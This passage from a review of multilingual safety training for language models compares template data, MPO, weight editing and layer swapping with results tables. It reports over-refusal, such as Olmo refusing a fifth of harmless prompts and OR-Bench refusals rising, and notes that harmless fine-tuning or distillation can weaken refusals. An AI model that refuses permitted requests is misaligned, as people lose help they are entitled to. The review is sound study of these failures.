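This process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several open models on a portion of this data, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation. They measured the results on a separate set of prompts in 60 languages, made by the same process:

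| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Harmful answers fell greatly, and Neuwinger and colleagues found a nearly equal drop in languages absent from the training data. But mathematics performance also fell substantially, which they suggest may be due to the general instruction data in the mix. Olmo also began to refuse a fifth of the harmless prompts, though that figure may be too high, since human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

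Results were weaker on tests from other sources. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic output in 17 languages, the toxicity rate rose from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama and from 4.7% to 5.8% for Apertus, but fell from 7.0% to 5.7% for Olmo. The models may have partly learned to recognise the kind of prompt that the templates produce.

CultureGuard, discussed in the previous section for its limited cultural adaptation, involves native speakers more directly. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, language models adapt the examples to each culture, a classifier filters them and native speakers validate them. The resulting 386,000 examples in nine languages train a guard model, so they don't change how the main model answers. This guard model did better outside English than ones trained on translated data, and also worked in languages it hadn't been trained on.

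How training examples are chosen can matter more than how many there are. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also report that LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, beat commercial moderation systems across 17 benchmarks after training on local harm categories and Singlish text. Adding plain translations to the training data made the model perform worse.

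### Copying English preferences

A different approach is to keep the translated examples but rely on them less. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the observation that models prefer safe answers much more strongly in English than in other languages. They measure this preference with a "reward gap":

$$G = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

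Here π is the model's probability for an answer to prompt *x*, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the safe answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the unsafe one, and the vertical bars give an answer's length in tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Since *e*<sup>1.58</sup> is about 4.9, each token of the safe answer was typically almost five times as probable as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only about 5% more probable in Swahili.

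While ordinary preference training simply widens this gap in each language, MPO trains the gap in the target language, *G<sub>t</sub>*, to match the original model's English gap on the same prompt:

$$L = (\beta G_t - G_{en})^2 + |\mathbf{h}_{en} - \mathbf{h}^{0}_{en}|^2$$

The loss *L* is averaged over all the prompts, and β is a scaling factor. With β set to 1, the first term is 2.25 when the English gap is 1.6 and the Swahili gap is 0.1. Training then widens the Swahili gap, but the same term narrows it if it grows beyond 1.6. The second term keeps the model's internal state for the English prompt, **h**<sub>en</sub>, close to its original value, which helps protect existing abilities.

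The method needs very little data. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into six languages. These are compliance rates on MultiJail, with direct preference optimisation on the same pairs for comparison:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Direct preference optimisation | MPO | Gemma 2 9B, before | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
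| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |

In Llama, ordinary preference training barely changed the rate for Swahili, as Shen and colleagues' results would suggest, but MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. So a better objective can overcome part of the limit. Average scores on mathematics, general knowledge and conversation changed little or improved slightly.

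The scoring counts only a meaningful refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama's English compliance rate also fell from 14.6% to 2.2%, even though English was supposed to be the fixed standard. This suggests the model became more likely to refuse in general. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments don't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from indiscriminate caution.

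The standard can be a language other than English, but the model must already strongly prefer safe answers in it. Chinese worked better than English for Qwen 2.5. Using the Swahili or Bengali gap as the standard raised Llama's average compliance rate, which is unsurprising because a target near zero teaches the model to be indifferent between safe and unsafe answers.

Other objectives make the model's internal states or answers more alike across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a multilingual consistency loss by Bu and colleagues, which makes the internal states for the same prompt in different languages point in similar directions. A basic loss of this kind for English and Swahili would be

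$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_{en}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{sw}}{|\mathbf{h}_{en}|\,|\mathbf{h}_{sw}|}$$

which is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 when the two states point the same way. This requires translated prompts but no model answers in Swahili, which saves a lot of work. However, two states can point the same way without either causing a refusal, so a consistency loss can spread good behaviour but not create it. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bu and colleagues' method improved transfer across languages and tasks.

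*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers. One of its objectives penalises differences between a model's answer probabilities for equivalent prompts in two languages, and a second penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. The method is meant to improve general consistency rather than safety.

### Editing a small part of the model

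Some researchers calculate a change to the weights instead of training the model. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) first identify a model's safety neurons in each language, as the earlier studies of shared neurons did. English shares fewer of these neurons with low-resource languages than with high-resource ones, so amplifying the English ones has uneven effects across languages. They therefore edit the weights leading into the safety neurons so that a harmful request in Bengali, for example, produces roughly the same activity there as its English version.

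Let *X* be the internal states that enter these neurons for harmful requests in the low-resource language, and *W* the weights that act on them. *Y* is the activity that the English versions produce. The difference that the edit has to make up is *D* = *Y* − *XW*, and the edit Δ is the one that minimises

$$\|X\Delta - D\|^2 + \gamma\,\|X_{safe}\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term brings the harmful requests closer to their English versions. The second limits changes to how the model processes harmless prompts, *X<sub>safe</sub>*, and the third keeps the edit small. A computer can solve this in one step, without gradual training.

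Suppose there is one neuron with a weight of 1. A harmful Bengali request enters as 2 and produces an activity of 2, while the English version produces 6. Raising the weight to 3 would close the difference. But if harmless prompts also enter as 2, the same edit would triple their activity. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the best compromise is to raise the weight to 2, which closes only half the difference. The method therefore works best when harmful and harmless prompts in the low-resource language already have different internal representations.

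The edit also has to be low-rank, meaning it can respond to only a few independent patterns in the input. This makes it less likely to fit accidental features of a small sample. In Llama 3.2 1B, a rank of 8 worked about as well as a rank of 512, with average unsafe rates of 15.5% and 16.2% respectively.

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts per language. These are the unsafe rates for two of their seven models, with MPO added in the last column:

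| Language | Llama 3.2 3B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, edit and MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% → 1.3% | 5.1% → 1.0% | 0% |
| Japanese | 25.2% → 10.9% | 12.5% → 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 35.1% → 20.8% | 31.3% → 19.2% | 3.5% |
| Hebrew | 12.5% → 14.7% | 15.3% → 7.7% | 3.5% |

The edit removed the smallest share of unsafe answers in languages where the model had less text to learn from. Across the seven models, it removed 16–41% of unsafe answers in Bengali and 25–81% in Japanese. In Hebrew, unsafe answers rose slightly in both Llama models, though the increase was small enough that it could be chance. MPO alone reduced Qwen's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali to 8.0%, so the edit seems more useful as an addition to training than as a replacement.

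Mathematics and general knowledge scores barely changed in these two models, but some others lost at least 2 points on one of the tests. Leaving out the utility anchors, the data meant to protect ordinary ability, reduced Llama 3.2 1B's mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0% without making it noticeably safer. As with MPO, the main results don't show how often the edited models refuse harmless requests.

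*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) combines editing with training. Its method trains the model on translated safety examples but updates only the parts responsible for refusal in a high-resource language.

### Swapping layers between models

Shin and Hwang's method combines two specialised copies of a model. One copy trains on 70,000–80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language, and the other on the 2,000 English safety examples. In each copy, the researchers measure how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size, then divide by the copy's total to get that layer's share of the change. If a layer's share is clearly larger in the safety copy, the combined model takes the layer from that copy. If it is clearly larger in the language copy, the model takes the layer from there, and if the shares are nearly equal, the two versions are averaged. A finer version of the method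 makes this choice separately for two parts of each layer.

The table gives unsafe rates on MultiJail for the layer-by-layer version. The two figures in each cell come from different LLM judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3Guard.

| Model and language | Original | Language copy | Safety copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8%, 36.1% | 57.9%, 54.8% | 11.8%, 12.4% | 12.8%, 11.8% |
| Llama, Bengali | 42.8%, 36.6% | 50.0%, 36.9% | 20.0%, 16.6% | 31.2%, 24.8% |
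| Llama, Telugu | 47.4%, 42.8% | 49.3%, 41.8% | 31.5%, 24.9% | 32.6%, 24.5% |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9%, 14.7% | 58.5%, 17.8% | 33.4%, 10.3% | 48.8%, 13.6% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 72.9%, 27.2% | 73.4%, 27.9% | 75.8%, 31.4% | 74.3%, 29.9% |

The combined Llama model is safer than the original in every language, but usually less safe than the safety copy alone. The advantage of swapping is that it keeps slightly more of the language training. The combined Llama model averaged 50.2% on mathematics problems in the four languages, compared with 48.7% for the safety copy and 51.5% for the original. Swapping didn't make Qwen any safer in Swahili.

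The Swahili rates are also very uncertain. One judge found almost four times as many unsafe answers from the original Llama as the other did. In a check of 50 prompts per language, the two judges agreed with human annotators on only 64% and 70% of the Swahili answers, and the annotators read Korean translations.

### When training makes a model less safe

Ordinary training can weaken refusals. Shin and Hwang trained their language copies on general instructions rather than harmful ones, yet average unsafe rates rose by 5 to 10 points, depending on the model and judge. Most of the increase came from Korean, where Qwen's rate rose from about 11% to over 40%. Changes in the other languages were much smaller and sometimes within the range of judge error.

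Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan that found the same problem when models learned new or invented languages from entirely harmless data. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore weaken its refusals without using any harmful examples. Testing the model in both English and Hausa, before and after adapting it, would show whether its refusals had weakened.

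Safety data can also backfire, since a safe answer can still be a bad training example. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a stronger one. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which several open models learned to refuse from the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of attacks by 16.6 points in the worst case. The researchers blamed ambiguous "boundary" refusals in the teacher's answers, and removing them reduced the damage.

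Excessive refusal is the opposite risk, and researchers measure it less often. Neuwinger and colleagues' results show why one test isn't enough. Preference training after imitation reduced Olmo's refusals on the harmless prompts they wrote from 28.4% to 19.8%, but raised its refusals on OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal, from 26.4% to 49.8%. They judge about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, but this can't explain the increase, since the prompts were the same before and after.

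### What the model learns from English

MPO, weight editing and layer swapping all transfer English decisions about what to refuse. This is reasonable for requests such as one for help with a poisoning. Zhao and colleagues defend the transfer on the grounds that safety guidelines are "universal principles", and leave the alignment of differing cultural values to future work. But a method that makes a model respond to Bengali as it does to English will also transfer the boundaries of the English categories.

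This could go wrong with *onnye onipa*, the Akan criticism whose literal translation, "he is not a person", sounds like dehumanising speech in English. If a developer included the English sentence among the harmful examples and translated it into Akan, weight editing would move the model's state for the Akan phrase towards its state for the English sentence. The model might then refuse to help someone complain about a selfish relative, and more accurate copying would make this error more likely.

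Methods that copy English refusals can also miss harms that English data leave out. If the model treats the English version of a question about a toxic local product as harmless, there is no English refusal to copy. Consistency objectives have the same weakness, and they would also reward a model for using the Chinese term *bu daode* exactly as English speakers use "immoral".

It may also be hard to transfer refusal without transferring other features of English. The small RefusEU model that learned refusal from English data and then answered Slovak prompts in English may be an example. Many repair methods assume that a model represents safety separately from the language it is reading, an assumption that *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) qualifies.

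Methods that rely less on English categories need more work from native speakers:

| Method | Source of the decision about what is harmful | Native speakers' work |
|---|---|---|
| MPO, weight editing, layer swapping | English examples and the model's English behaviour | Optional checks of translations |
| Templates | Labels on the English prompts, with local names added by a language model | Checking a sample |
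| CultureGuard | English categories with adapted examples | Validating examples in each language |
| Local categories and examples | Local speakers | Defining harms, and writing and labelling examples |

Templates are only a partial solution. They can put a local extremist group into a prompt about extremism, but every version keeps the label of the English original. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local name can make a request more serious than that label suggests. Local names still add some coverage. With the wording held constant, local and generic versions caused failures at about the same rate, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same requests.

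Only local categories and labels fully avoid the problem, but they are expensive. Using local data only where English is likely to mislead would reduce the cost. In weight editing, for example, Akan speakers could supply ordinary uses of *onnye onipa* for the set of harmless prompts, and the second term of the equation would limit changes to how the model handles them. This is untested, because Liang and colleagues translated their harmless prompts from existing datasets.

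Collecting simpler judgements would also help. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of preference pairs. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a version of it, combined with imitation training, reduced toxic output in Singlish by 99%. Singlish is close to English, though, so the models could already process much of it. In a language such as Kamba, a model might learn little from even perfect local labels until it has been trained on more ordinary text.
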